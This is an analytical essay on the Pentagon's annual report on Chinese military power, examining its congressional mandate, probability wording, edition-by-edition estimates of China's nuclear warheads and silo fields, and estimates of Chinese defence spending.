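# The Pentagon's Annual Report on Chinese Military Power as a One-Sided Public Assessment, and as a Model for Reporting on AI

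## What the Pentagon's China report is and how it is made

The China Military Power Report is an annual report on China's armed forces. The US Secretary of Defense sends it to Congress and publishes an unclassified version. Its official title is now "Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China". Congress has required it since 2000. It covers Chinese strategy, the size and equipment of the People's Liberation Army (the PLA, China's main military force), military exercises, defence spending and contacts with the US military. In 2022 the assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific called it "the most authoritative, unclassified articulation of PRC capability and strategy" available in the United States.

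China has no part in writing the report. It is a unilateral public assessment, meaning that one government publishes an account of a rival's capabilities without the rival's agreement or data, and the rival has no right to correct it. Governments also learn about each other's forces through data exchanges, in which each side declares facts about its own forces that both have agreed to share, and inspectors sometimes check them. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. In a defence white paper, by contrast, a state describes its own policy and forces in its own words, as China did in *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019).

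These documents go wrong in different ways. A false entry in a data exchange breaks an agreement, and an inspector may find it. A white paper can mislead by leaving things out, though the government that issues it knows the facts. A unilateral assessment may be honest and still wrong, because it is made from outside and the one government that could correct it has reasons to keep quiet. Beijing would have to give the true number to rebut an overestimate of its missiles convincingly, and an underestimate might suit it. So Chinese silence about a figure is poor evidence that the figure is right.

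A unilateral assessment does not need the other country's consent. The exchange of data under New START stopped when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but the Pentagon can publish on the PLA however bad relations with Beijing become. It can also cover activities that no state would declare, such as hacking into another country's computer networks.

Most of the report's disputed numbers are estimates or projections. An estimate describes what exists now, or existed at a stated date, and is inferred from incomplete evidence. The best-known one is the count of China's nuclear warheads. A projection describes what will exist at a future date if certain assumptions, stated or unstated, hold. An estimate is right or wrong when it is made, even if nobody finds out for years, while a projection can be reasonable when made and still turn out wrong because Beijing changed its plans.

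### What Congress asked for

The report's legal basis is Section 1202 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999). Defence authorization acts are the yearly laws in which Congress sets military policy, and they often include reporting duties. Section 1202 required the Secretary of Defense to report by March 1 each year to the Senate committees on Armed Services and Foreign Relations and the House committees on Armed Services and International Relations (now Foreign Affairs). The Secretary had to address the probable development of Chinese grand strategy, military organizations and operational concepts "through the next 20 years".

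Congress asked for "analyses and forecasts" on eight matters, four of which mention Taiwan. They include the goals of Chinese strategy; the size, location and capabilities of China's strategic, land, sea and air forces; developments in doctrine; and efforts to obtain advanced technology, including through espionage.

Some of Congress's wording presupposes part of the answer. The Secretary was to report on trends in Chinese strategy "that would be designed to establish" China as the leading political power in the Asia-Pacific, and on military doctrine, focusing on, among other things, efforts "to conduct preemptive strikes". Congress did not explicitly ask where the PLA was weak, how certain the report's judgments were, or how earlier forecasts had turned out. The Department can include all this anyway, and it does write about PLA weaknesses, but an edition with no error ranges and no review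 of past forecasts would still have met the 1999 requirements.

In Section 1201, immediately before it, the U.S. Congress barred the Secretary from authorizing any military contact that would create a security risk by exposing any of twelve areas to the PLA, among them nuclear operations, advanced logistics and the Defense Department's laboratories. Congress wanted to know more about Chinese forces while letting China learn less about American ones, which is close to the opposite of a data exchange. However, it also required the Secretary to submit a one-time report, due in March 2000, listing the Chinese facilities that the Department had asked to visit and been refused, and the American facilities where the United States had turned the PLA away.

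The two sections also differ slightly in their wording on classification. Congress said that the one-off report on contacts "shall be unclassified, but may contain a classified annex", so the public document is the report and any annex supplements it. For the annual report on Chinese military power, Congress required "both classified and unclassified form". Readers of the public version cannot tell how much longer or more detailed the classified one is, or whether its numbers are more exact.

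Congress rewrote the mandate in Section 1246 of the fiscal 2010 act, which became law on October 28, 2009. It changed the report's subject from China's "military strategy" to "military and security developments" involving China, and changed the title to match. It dropped the language about preemptive strikes and a transformation in military affairs, and added military training as a topic. It also told the Secretary to cover US-China engagement and cooperation on security, including contacts between the two militaries. Some differences between editions before and after 2010 therefore result from the new mandate rather than from changes in the PLA.

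The public versions from 2020 to 2025 all came out between the start of September and December 23, months after the original March deadline. Most of the data in an edition describe the year before, so the information about China's forces is often about twelve months old when it is published.

### From intelligence to public text

The Department has published little about how it writes an edition. The law makes the Secretary responsible for the report, and the policy side of the Pentagon presents it. The assistant secretary who praised the report in 2022, for example, worked in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Officials introducing past editions have described the text as the Department's own, coordinated with other parts of the government before release. So the report comes from the people who make policy towards China, who draw on the work of people who collect intelligence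 about it. The similarly named *China Military Power* (2019) is a separate publication by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main body for intelligence analysis.

The Department has ample intelligence to draw on for the report. Besides the Defense Intelligence Agency, it houses the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and specialist centres in the armed services that study foreign ships, aircraft and missiles. The public text does not usually show which of them supplied a given figure.

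Secret material needs clearance before it can go into the public version. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, the official who classified a piece of information, or that official's successor or superior, can generally declassify it. The Pentagon's policy staff therefore cannot publish what another agency has classified on their own authority. The Department also has a security review office that checks official texts before release. It is hard to observe how these steps change a figure, but reviewers might, for example, approve one only after the drafters had rounded it or removed its date or the method behind it.

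Where the evidence is public, an outsider can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. For example, the December 2025 edition of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* argues that Beijing is trying to compel Taiwan to unify with China, and no longer only to deter a declaration of independence. Part of the evidence is wording left out of official Chinese statements. The February 2025 statement from China's yearly conference on Taiwan policy omitted a line on promoting the "peaceful development" of relations across the strait, which had been in the 2023 and 2024 statements. In March, the Chinese government's annual work report did not mention peaceful reunification.

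The work report is weak evidence. The Department itself notes that the phrase had appeared in only one such report in five years, so its absence in 2025 was normal. It also cites a later statement from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office that peaceful unification remained basic policy, and takes this as a sign of continuity in China's overall strategy. The missing line in the conference statement is better evidence because it is a change from the previous two years. The Department also cites the scale of China's military operations around the island. The conclusion may well be right, and anyone can check it because the documents are public.

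Other judgements are much harder for an outsider to check. In the executive summary, the Department writes that PLA strikes "could potentially range up to" 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China and, "in sufficient volume", could seriously disrupt the US presence in a conflict. The summary does not specify the weapons or what volume would be sufficient, and it gives no ranges of uncertainty. The public text also presents a single departmental view, so if someone in the Defense Intelligence Agency thinks a number is too high, the public will not learn it from the report. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, an agency can put its dissent on record.

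### What "probably" means

American intelligence agencies assign numerical ranges to words that express probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, defines seven such ranges.

| Expression | Chance that the statement is true |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
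| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, almost certainly | 95–99% |

"Probably" is a weaker word than it sounds. At the bottom of its band, 45 of every 100 such statements should turn out false. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims, each "probably" true, the chance that all three hold is between about 17% (0.55 cubed) and 51% (0.8 cubed), so the conclusion can easily be more likely false than true.

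The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. Analysts may think an event very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. The directive tells them not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

These rules bind the intelligence agencies, but the Pentagon's policy office is not one of them. Editions of the China report often use "probably" and "likely", and where a sentence comes nearly intact from an intelligence product, the percentages presumably apply. An outsider cannot tell such a sentence from one in which a policy official used the words in their everyday sense. The table of contents of the December 2025 edition lists no key to the terms or section on methods.

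Some of the most important judgements include no word of probability. In the 2025 executive summary, the Department of Defense lists goals that the PLA "must be able to achieve" by 2027, among them a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. It then rephrases them, saying that by the end of that year China "expects to be able to fight and win" a war over Taiwan. Leaders may set a goal because they doubt that their army is on course, whereas expecting to be able to win means believing the goal will be met. The summary gives no evidence for moving from the goal to the expectation. A hurried reader could also mistake the second statement for the Pentagon's own projection that the PLA will be able to win, but neither statement makes that projection.

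The summary reaches more people than the rest of the text. The headline of Noury's (2025) article on the edition, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, published on December 24, 2025, repeats a sentence from the summary almost word for word.

### The December 2025 edition

The 2025 edition came out on December 23, 2025. Its preface calls the Defense Department the Department of War, the name the Trump administration prefers, and describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years. The main text has five chapters and is 68 pages long.

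Chapter 1 covers China's national strategy and its relations with the United States. Chapter 2, the longest at 24 pages, covers the PLA's strategy and capabilities in 2024, including its goals for 2027, doctrine, readiness, leadership, cyber and space forces, nuclear forces and paramilitary forces. About three of those pages deal with nuclear developments and about five with corruption, so the report covers weaknesses even though Congress did not list them in 1999. Chapter 3 describes the PLA's exercises, operations and use of pressure short of war in 2024, and about eight of its 21 pages are on the Taiwan Strait. Chapter 4 covers spending, the defence industry, technology, the arms trade and espionage. Chapter 5 covers three special topics: emerging technology, Chinese coercion, and the pressure on Taiwan.

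The Pentagon needs no intelligence collection to report on its own dealings with the PLA. The edition records that the US Secretary of Defense and China's defence minister spoke by video in April 2024 and met in May, and that regular talks resumed after being dormant since 2020 or earlier. It also records that the PLA rejected a meeting with the Secretary in November 2024, and that late in the year the PLA did not take up a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer. The report says in one paragraph that the PLA "denied" this call and in another that it "ignored" it. Refusing a call and not answering the request are different diplomatic signals, and a Chinese official with a right of correction could have said which it was.

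The Department of Defense concludes from China's record of cancelling such meetings that Beijing uses them to reward or punish the United States and does not value them for their own sake. This is an inference about motive, and evidence earlier on the same page complicates it. There the Department writes that Beijing kept pushing for contact in 2024 despite the tensions, because it saw engagement as useful for gauging American intentions and fostering a stable environment for China's development.

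No 2026 edition appears to have come out by December 5, 2026. That would not be unusual, since the last two appeared on December 18, 2024 and December 23, 2025.

### The expiry date

As amended, Section 1202 requires the report only until January 31, 2027, which covers a 2026 edition. In 2025, several members of Congress proposed extending the requirement to January 31, 2030. Representative Finstad of Minnesota proposed this in August as an amendment to the House's defence bill for fiscal 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). He introduced a separate bill, H.R. 5180, on September 8, according to Bill Sponsor (2025), a website that republishes bills. That bill has the same end date (PolicySoup, *H.R. 5180 (119th) Bill Overview*). A Senate bill with the same extension, S. 2884, followed on September 18 (U.S. Congress, *China Military Power Transparency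 Act of 2025*, 2025).

Finstad's amendment would also have lengthened the list of subjects, which by then had at least ten numbered paragraphs, up from the original eight. It would have added biotechnology, purchases of foreign farmland, and the role China's cyber forces would probably play in a war against the United States. It would also have required the Secretary to report on how China "will conduct" a campaign of economic warfare, an invasion or a blockade against Taiwan. Taken literally, that wording calls for an account of how such a campaign would go, not how likely it is. It is hard to see how anyone could write that account without basing assumptions on other assumptions.

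Congress seems to have left the 2027 date alone in the fiscal 2026 act, Public Law 119-60. The evidence for this is indirect. In June 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers proposed an extension in their fiscal 2027 bills, which they would have had little reason to do if the requirement already ran to 2030. Bill Sponsor's copy of the House bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the "extension and modification" of the report in Section 1245. Bill Sponsor's copy of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would extend it in Section 1237, under a heading that returns to the old name, "military power". There were also proposals to widen the report again. In March 2026 With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from a group that backs military veterans in Congress, included adding an assessment of China's progress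 toward artificial general intelligence.

By October 15, 2026, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). An extension takes effect only if it is in the final act that both chambers pass and the president signs. If the requirement lapsed, the Department could still choose to publish the report, but it could also stop, or skip a year in which the findings were awkward for its diplomacy with Beijing.

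## Estimates of China's nuclear warheads, edition by edition

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon first published an estimate in September 2020, and anyone can now compare one edition with the next. In five years the estimate roughly tripled, and the projection for 2030 rose from a little over 400 warheads to more than 1,000.

The series begins with the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2020* (2020). The table below takes the wording of the 2022 edition from Erickson (2022), a set of extracts compiled by a scholar at the US Naval War College, and the wording of the 2023 edition from The Japan Times (2023). The 2024 estimate comes from *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024) by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington that also makes its own estimates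 of the world's nuclear arsenals.

| Edition published | Data run to | Stockpile estimate | Main projections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1, 2020 | End of 2019 | Low 200s | At least double over the next decade |
| November 3, 2021 | End of 2020 | No new figure | Up to 700 by 2027; at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| November 29, 2022 | End of 2021 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued |
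| October 19, 2023 | May 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 18, 2024 | Mid-2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 23, 2025 | End of 2024 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

Several of these figures are lower limits, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate of growth. "More than 500" in May 2023 and "more than 600" in mid-2024 could mean that China added 100 warheads in a year, but they are also consistent with an increase from 590 to 610.

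The 2021 projections are also less firm than they look. The Department of Defense wrote that faster growth "may enable" China to have up to 700 deliverable warheads by 2027, which would be consistent with any number below 700. It also wrote that China "likely intends" to have at least 1,000 by 2030, which could be true even if China tried and fell short. By 2023, the department was forecasting that China would "probably" have more than 1,000 by 2030.

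The figures may not all describe the same thing. The Department has referred variously to "operational" warheads, "deliverable" warheads and the "stockpile". In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the latest FAS estimate of the arsenal, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) object to the term "operational" because American and Russian warheads in that category are on missiles or at bomber bases, whereas the PLA is thought to keep nearly all of its warheads apart from the launchers.

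### What the figures imply per year

A stockpile that doubles in ten years grows by about 7.2% a year. If "low 200s" means 220, at that rate China would add about 16 warheads in the first year and 30 in the last, and would have had about 310 at the end of 2024. The estimate for that date is twice as high. The next table uses 620 for "low 600s" and compares the growth the Department expected in 2020, the growth it later reported, and the growth now needed to meet its projection.

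| Path | Warheads added per year | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling in ten years, from 220 | 22 on average | 7% |
| Reported, end of 2019 to end of 2024 | 80 | 23% |
| Needed to reach 1,000 at the end of 2030 | 63 | 8% |
| Needed to reach 1,000 at the start of 2030 | 76 | 10% |

The choice of 220 and 620 makes little difference. If "low" means up to 30 above the round hundred, the reported growth was between 74 and 86 warheads a year, and the growth now needed is between 62 and 80 a year.

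So production can slow somewhat and China can still reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. A straight line from 220 at the end of 2019 to 1,000 in 2030 gives between 575 and 610 at the end of 2024, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end of that year or the start. The estimate of 620 is on or slightly above the line. The best defence of the 2025 edition's claim that the PLA "remains on track" is that China had been building faster than the line required, so it was still on pace after the slowdown removed most of its lead.

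But the projection is compatible with the slowdown only if the slowdown was mild or brief. The stockpile was above 600 in mid-2024 and in the low 600s at the end of the year. If "low 600s" means no more than 630, China added fewer than 30 warheads in those six months, a rate of less than 60 a year. At 60 a year from 620, the stockpile would reach 980 at the end of 2030, and at 30 a year it would reach only 800. In the passage on the stockpile, the Department of Defense gives no production rate for 2024 and no reason to expect production to pick up again.

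A shortage of missiles is a plausible explanation for both the slowdown and the unchanged projection, though nothing public confirms it. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the 2025 edition lists 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 50 more than a year earlier, but the same 400 missiles. At least 150 launchers therefore had no missile. Kristensen and colleagues also think that China has probably made warheads ahead of the missiles that will carry them. If so, China might well have paused warhead production until missile production caught up, while keeping the same target for 2030.

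A 2026 edition would help show whether China is adding warheads at the required pace. It would be if the edition put the stockpile at about 690 at the end of 2025. If the figure were still in the low 600s, China would need to add between 76 and 95 a year from then on. Because the date matters, a small error in Kristensen and colleagues' article needs correcting. The article once quotes the Pentagon as writing that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s "through 2025", but the Pentagon wrote "through 2024", as the article has it elsewhere.

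The projections look like a simple extrapolation, since the figures of 700 warheads for 2027, 1,000 for 2030 and 1,500 for 2035 rise by exactly 100 a year. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon: Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Exceeds 400 Warheads* describes the 2035 figure as an extrapolation of the previous year's estimate. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon carried forward the yearly additions from 2019 to 2023. They call the result feasible, but it depends on how many silos China fills, how many warheads it puts on each missile and how much plutonium it makes. A straight line is a reasonable first guess when little else is known, but it doesn't account for these factors, so a delay at a reactor or missile factory wouldn't change the projection until it affected the warhead count.

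### How outsiders infer the number of warheads

Warheads are small and easy to hide, and the PLA keeps most of China's in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains, where satellite images cannot show how many there are. Researchers without access to secret intelligence have to infer the number from things they can see or estimate. China's stocks of nuclear explosive material limit how many warheads it could have made, and its missiles and launchers suggest how many it would have a use for.

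China's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limits how many warheads it can build. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. They judge this enough for the recent doubling of the arsenal and possibly for about 1,000 warheads by 2030. An arsenal of 1,000 would leave 2.9 kilograms of plutonium for each warhead. If China's designs need 4 kilograms, the stock is enough for only about 725 warheads. Nobody outside China knows the true requirement, so the limit is uncertain by hundreds of warheads.

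China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s. In the 2020 edition, the Department of Defense judged that China could at least double its warhead stockpile without making more plutonium. By the 2024 edition, it thought China would probably need to resume production this decade. The expected source is a pair of fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast. China describes them as civilian, but they could also produce weapons-grade plutonium. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that they could produce more than 330 kilograms a year. At 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for roughly 80 to 110 warheads a year, close to the pace in the Pentagon's projections.

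China had planned to bring the first of the reactors online in 2023, but in the 2025 edition the Department of Defense thought it was probably still being tested and the second was still under construction. Some experts also regard breeder reactors as a very inefficient way to make weapons material. The delay need not affect the projection for 2030 if existing stocks are enough for 1,000 warheads. It would matter much more for the projection of 1,500 by 2035, which the Pentagon has left out of every edition since 2022.

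In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Hui Zhang considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume. Zhang draws on Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have seldom used, and argues that the buildup relies on warhead designs China completed before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. If some of those designs are compact and use little plutonium, China can make more warheads from its existing stock.

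Counting warheads from the missiles requires more judgement. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has 475 ICBM launchers, that more than 300 may have missiles, and that these missiles could deliver over 400 warheads. They assign roughly 100 warheads to shorter-range missiles. China's six ballistic missile submarines have 12 launch tubes each, which adds 72 warheads if every missile carries one. That makes about 570. The rest of their total of 620 is presumably bomber weapons and any extra warheads on the submarines' missiles.

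Nearly every step of this calculation involves an assumption about Chinese practice. The DF-26, for example, is a medium-to-long-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China has about 300 launchers for it, up from 18 in 2018. Kristensen and colleagues assume that most of them have conventional missions, and assign about 100 nuclear warheads to the whole force. An analyst who assigned a warhead to every launcher would add about 200 to China's total without any new evidence. Some missiles can also carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-41, China's newest ICBM deployed in significant numbers, can carry up to three, but nobody outside China knows whether every DF-41 carries that many.

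### What the silo fields changed

The largest uncertainty of this kind arose in the summer of 2021, when researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in China. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California found the first in commercial satellite images, near Yumen in the deserts of Gansu province. Within weeks, Korda and Kristensen of FAS identified a second near Hami in Xinjiang, and Roderick Lee, an analyst at a US Air Force research institute, found a third, now usually called the Yulin field, in Inner Mongolia.

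Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced about three kilometres apart. They date the start of construction to March 2020. China is also building 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5, in mountains further east. This brings the total to about 350, more than the number of ICBMs Russia keeps in silos. In the 2020 and 2021 editions, the Pentagon put China's whole ICBM force at about 100 missiles.

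The 2020 edition had contained a hint of this. The Department of Defense printed commercial images of new silos at a PLA training range, which a non-governmental organization had identified in 2019. The department took the silos as evidence that China wanted to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, but it did not foresee three fields with hundreds of silos. This was not a great failure of observation, since the edition's data ended in December 2019, three months before the digging began. However, its projection that the number of warheads would only double was already out of date when it was published.

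A silo may hold no missile, and a missile in a silo may carry no warhead. China would need 320 warheads to put one single-warhead DF-31 in each of the 320 desert silos, 960 if it used three-warhead DF-41s, and far fewer if it left many silos empty as decoys. Empty silos are militarily useful because an attacker who can't tell which ones are full has to aim at all of them. The discovery of the silos therefore greatly raised the number of warheads China might want, but gave no evidence of how many it had.

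Since then the Pentagon has reported that China is filling the silos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's New China Report Details CCP's Growing Military Arsenal*, the Pentagon judged in the 2023 edition that China had probably finished the three fields in 2022, with at least 300 silos, and had loaded at least some of the silos. In the 2025 edition the Pentagon wrote that the PLA had "likely loaded more than 100" silos with DF-31-class missiles, but didn't state whether those missiles carried warheads.

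Outside observers have not been able to confirm the loading. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading at any of the three fields, though they note that it could have happened between satellite passes. They did see more than 30 silos at Yumen under camouflage covers in April and May 2024. The covers were too low for loading a missile and probably hid repairs to faulty silo lids, which American intelligence had linked to corruption in the PLA's missile force. They also see continuing construction at all three fields and think that the fields may be some years from full operation. This contradicts the judgement that China had probably finished them in 2022, unless "finished" meant only that the silos had been dug.

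### Why the estimates and projections changed

The biggest revision came between the 2020 and 2021 editions. The 2020 edition put the stockpile in the low 200s and projected that it would at least double by about 2030. The 2021 edition, published 14 months later, raised that projection to at least 1,000 warheads. The Department of Defense attributed the revision to a change in China's behaviour, saying that Beijing had "accelerated its nuclear expansion" since the previous report.

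China was building much faster in 2021 than in 2019, but its plans may not have changed. Zhang dates the decision about the scale of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, after China's leaders had come to see the United States as their main adversary and to worry that American missile defences and precision weapons could disarm them. If he is right, the plan was about four years old when the Pentagon forecast a doubling, and the United States, or at least the public, found out about it only in 2021. Zhang relies on Chinese writings, not the decision itself, so his dating is also an inference. But silo fields of this size require years of design and preparation, so China probably made the decision well before March 2020.

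The 2021 projection also involved a new assumption about plutonium. In 2020 the Department had pointed to what China could build with the material it already had. A year later it assumed that China would use some of its new reactors and reprocessing plants for weapons. It also mentioned a Western think tank's calculation that the reactors could supply enough plutonium for more than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. The reactors fell behind schedule, but the projection for 2030 stayed the same.

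In an official summary of the 2022 edition, the Department of Defense wrote that China had "probably accelerated its nuclear expansion" in 2021 and now had more than 400 warheads. The Pentagon had expected the stockpile to take ten years to double, but it had doubled in two or three.

Part of that jump may have been a correction of an earlier underestimate. Graphic News' *Pentagon says China planning big increase in nuclear arsenal* (2020) gave the Pentagon's figure in the low 200s alongside FAS's 2020 estimate of about 320. The gap may partly reflect different definitions, because the Pentagon was counting "operational" warheads and FAS the whole stockpile. But if the true number in 2020 was nearer to 320, growth to 620 by the end of 2024 would be 60 warheads a year, or 14%, rather than 80 a year, or 23%. That would still be a very rapid buildup, but the later slowdown would look less abrupt,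 and the 63 to 76 warheads a year now needed for 2030 would be at least as fast as the average since 2020. The Pentagon's 2025 edition still uses the low 200s as its starting point, repeating the figure next to the current estimate without suggesting that it might have been too low.

The projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 was merely a new assumption, which the Pentagon explicitly made conditional on the pace of expansion continuing. Later editions dropped it, possibly because of the reactor delays, doubts about the pace, or a preference for shorter forecasts. American officials nevertheless used the projection in public argument. Kristensen and colleagues point out that even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current US stockpile, which is hard to reconcile with officials' claims that China is becoming America's nuclear "peer".

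The 2023 edition described China as "on track to exceed previous projections", but a senior defence official told journalists that the Pentagon was not trying to suggest "a very large departure" from the earlier path, as AFP's *US says China building up nuclear capacity faster than expected* (2023) reported. The official's account fits the numbers better, because the projection for 2030 had moved only from "at least 1,000" to "over 1,000", and 500 warheads in May 2023 was only slightly ahead of steady growth to that total.

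Unlike these changes, the slowdown reported in the 2025 edition concerns what the Pentagon believes China actually did in 2024. It is also the only revision since 2020 that makes China's buildup look slower. The Department's decision to publish it is some evidence against the idea that it always chooses the most alarming reading, though the Department also left its projection unchanged, which is some evidence for that idea.

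Some critics think the Pentagon's numbers are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the report has a bad record on the growth of China's nuclear forces. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider also complains that the 2025 edition gives no estimate for the current year, for the first time in many years. But the 2021 edition had no new estimate either, and the Pentagon published its first one only in 2020.

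Cotton's remark is fair for the 2020 projection, which was far too low, but not for older forecasts. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1984 that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon published that year. American agencies thus expected a buildup in the 1980s and 1990s that did not happen, and in 2020 they missed most of one that was under way. Assuming that the true figure is always higher than the published one, as Schneider's argument suggests, would have made the earlier forecasts worse.

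### How independent the other estimates are

FAS and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes a yearbook on armaments, also estimate the size of China's nuclear arsenal, so their figures are the obvious ones to check the Pentagon's against.

| Pentagon's estimate | FAS estimate | SIPRI estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low 200s (end of 2019) | 320 (2020) | 320 (January 2020) |
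| More than 400 (2022 edition) | 410 (March 2023) | 410 (January 2023) |
| More than 500 (May 2023) | 500 (January 2024) | 500 (January 2024) |
| Low 600s (end of 2024) | 600 (March 2025) | 600 (January 2025) |

In 2020, outside estimates were about 100 warheads higher than the Pentagon's. Since the 2022 edition, they have closely tracked the Pentagon's figures, usually a few months after publication. Kristensen and colleagues estimate 620 warheads for 2026. Zhang, writing in December 2026, also uses 620 and cites SIPRI's description of the arsenal as the fastest growing in the world.

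The FAS and SIPRI columns match because Kristensen and Korda, who lead the FAS estimates, have for years also written SIPRI's chapter on the world's nuclear forces. The two columns amount to one outside estimate, so much of the agreement in the table is not strong confirmation.

That estimate now depends in part on the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce a total above 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, their count would be about 460. They nevertheless adopt 620 and conclude that many of the warheads must be for missiles that China is still putting into service. This is sensible if the Pentagon has good secret evidence, but a reader who then cites FAS in support of the Pentagon's figure is counting the same evidence twice.

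The Pentagon, in turn, used commercial images from a non-governmental group when it discussed the new silos in 2020 and 2021, and its 2021 edition included the think tank's plutonium calculation. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which governments and researchers build on each other's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing it. They also consult officials privately, so matching estimates may not be independent even when neither side drew on the other's published reports.

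The outside work is most valuable for checking physical facts. Anyone can buy images of Yumen and count the silos, so a government that invented 120 of them would soon be found out. FAS used the same images to look for missile loading and reported that it had not seen any on a large scale. No comparable check exists for the number of warheads. The Pentagon and FAS figures both now imply 620 warheads. Outsiders can tie about 460 of these to forces they can observe, by making assumptions about what those forces carry, but they rely on the Pentagon for the other 160 or so.

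This makes the FAS figure for 2026 limited evidence on whether growth has slowed. The estimate rose from 600 in March 2025 to 620 in July 2026, a pace so slow that China would have fewer than 700 warheads in 2030. But the new figure relies on an edition whose warhead estimate stops at the end of 2024. If China had added 100 warheads since then and kept them in storage, the FAS estimate would probably be much the same.

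## Estimates of what China spends on its military

China's military spending is easier to estimate than its warhead count because the government announces a total defence budget every March. For 2024 it was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $231 billion. The government doesn't say how much of this goes to weapons or research, although it calls the budget open and transparent. It also pays for some military activities from other budgets, so most outside analysts think China spends more than it announces.

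Official defense budgets normally leave out some military spending. The US Defense Department's budget excludes most veterans' benefits, the Coast Guard and much of the cost of nuclear warheads, which other departments pay for. How large China's spending looks next to America's depends heavily on which of these items an analyst adds and whether they are added for both countries.

### From the announced budget to the estimate

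In the 2025 edition, the Department of Defense estimates that China "probably" spent a total of $304–377 billion on its military in 2024, 32% to 63% more than the announced budget of $231 billion. The department adds six items to that budget: the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force), provincial security spending, veterans' affairs, mobilization for war, defence-related research and development, and capital spending. It gives a separate figure only for the People's Armed Police, but readers can calculate the combined cost of the other five by subtraction.

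| Billion dollars, 2024 | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced budget | 231 | 231 |
| People's Armed Police | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| The other five items together | 49.5 | 122.5 |
| Total | 304 | 377 |

The Department gives one list of items for the whole range. The natural reading is that counting these items adds at least $73 billion to the announced budget, and that uncertainty about their cost could add as much as another $73 billion. But the Department doesn't explain the width of its range, and some of that width may come from converting yuan into dollars.

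Uncertainty about cost can also hide a choice about what to count. "Provincial security spending" could mean a small part of local police budgets or most of them, and the Department doesn't say how much it included.

In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) estimate the cost of each item they add. Their list differs a little from the Pentagon's. They list the Coast Guard but not mobilization or provincial security, and they exclude nuclear warhead material and intelligence. The last column of the table adjusts for Chinese prices.

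| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars, market exchange rate | Billion dollars, adjusted for prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| Military pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional defence research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast Guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Defence construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
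| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

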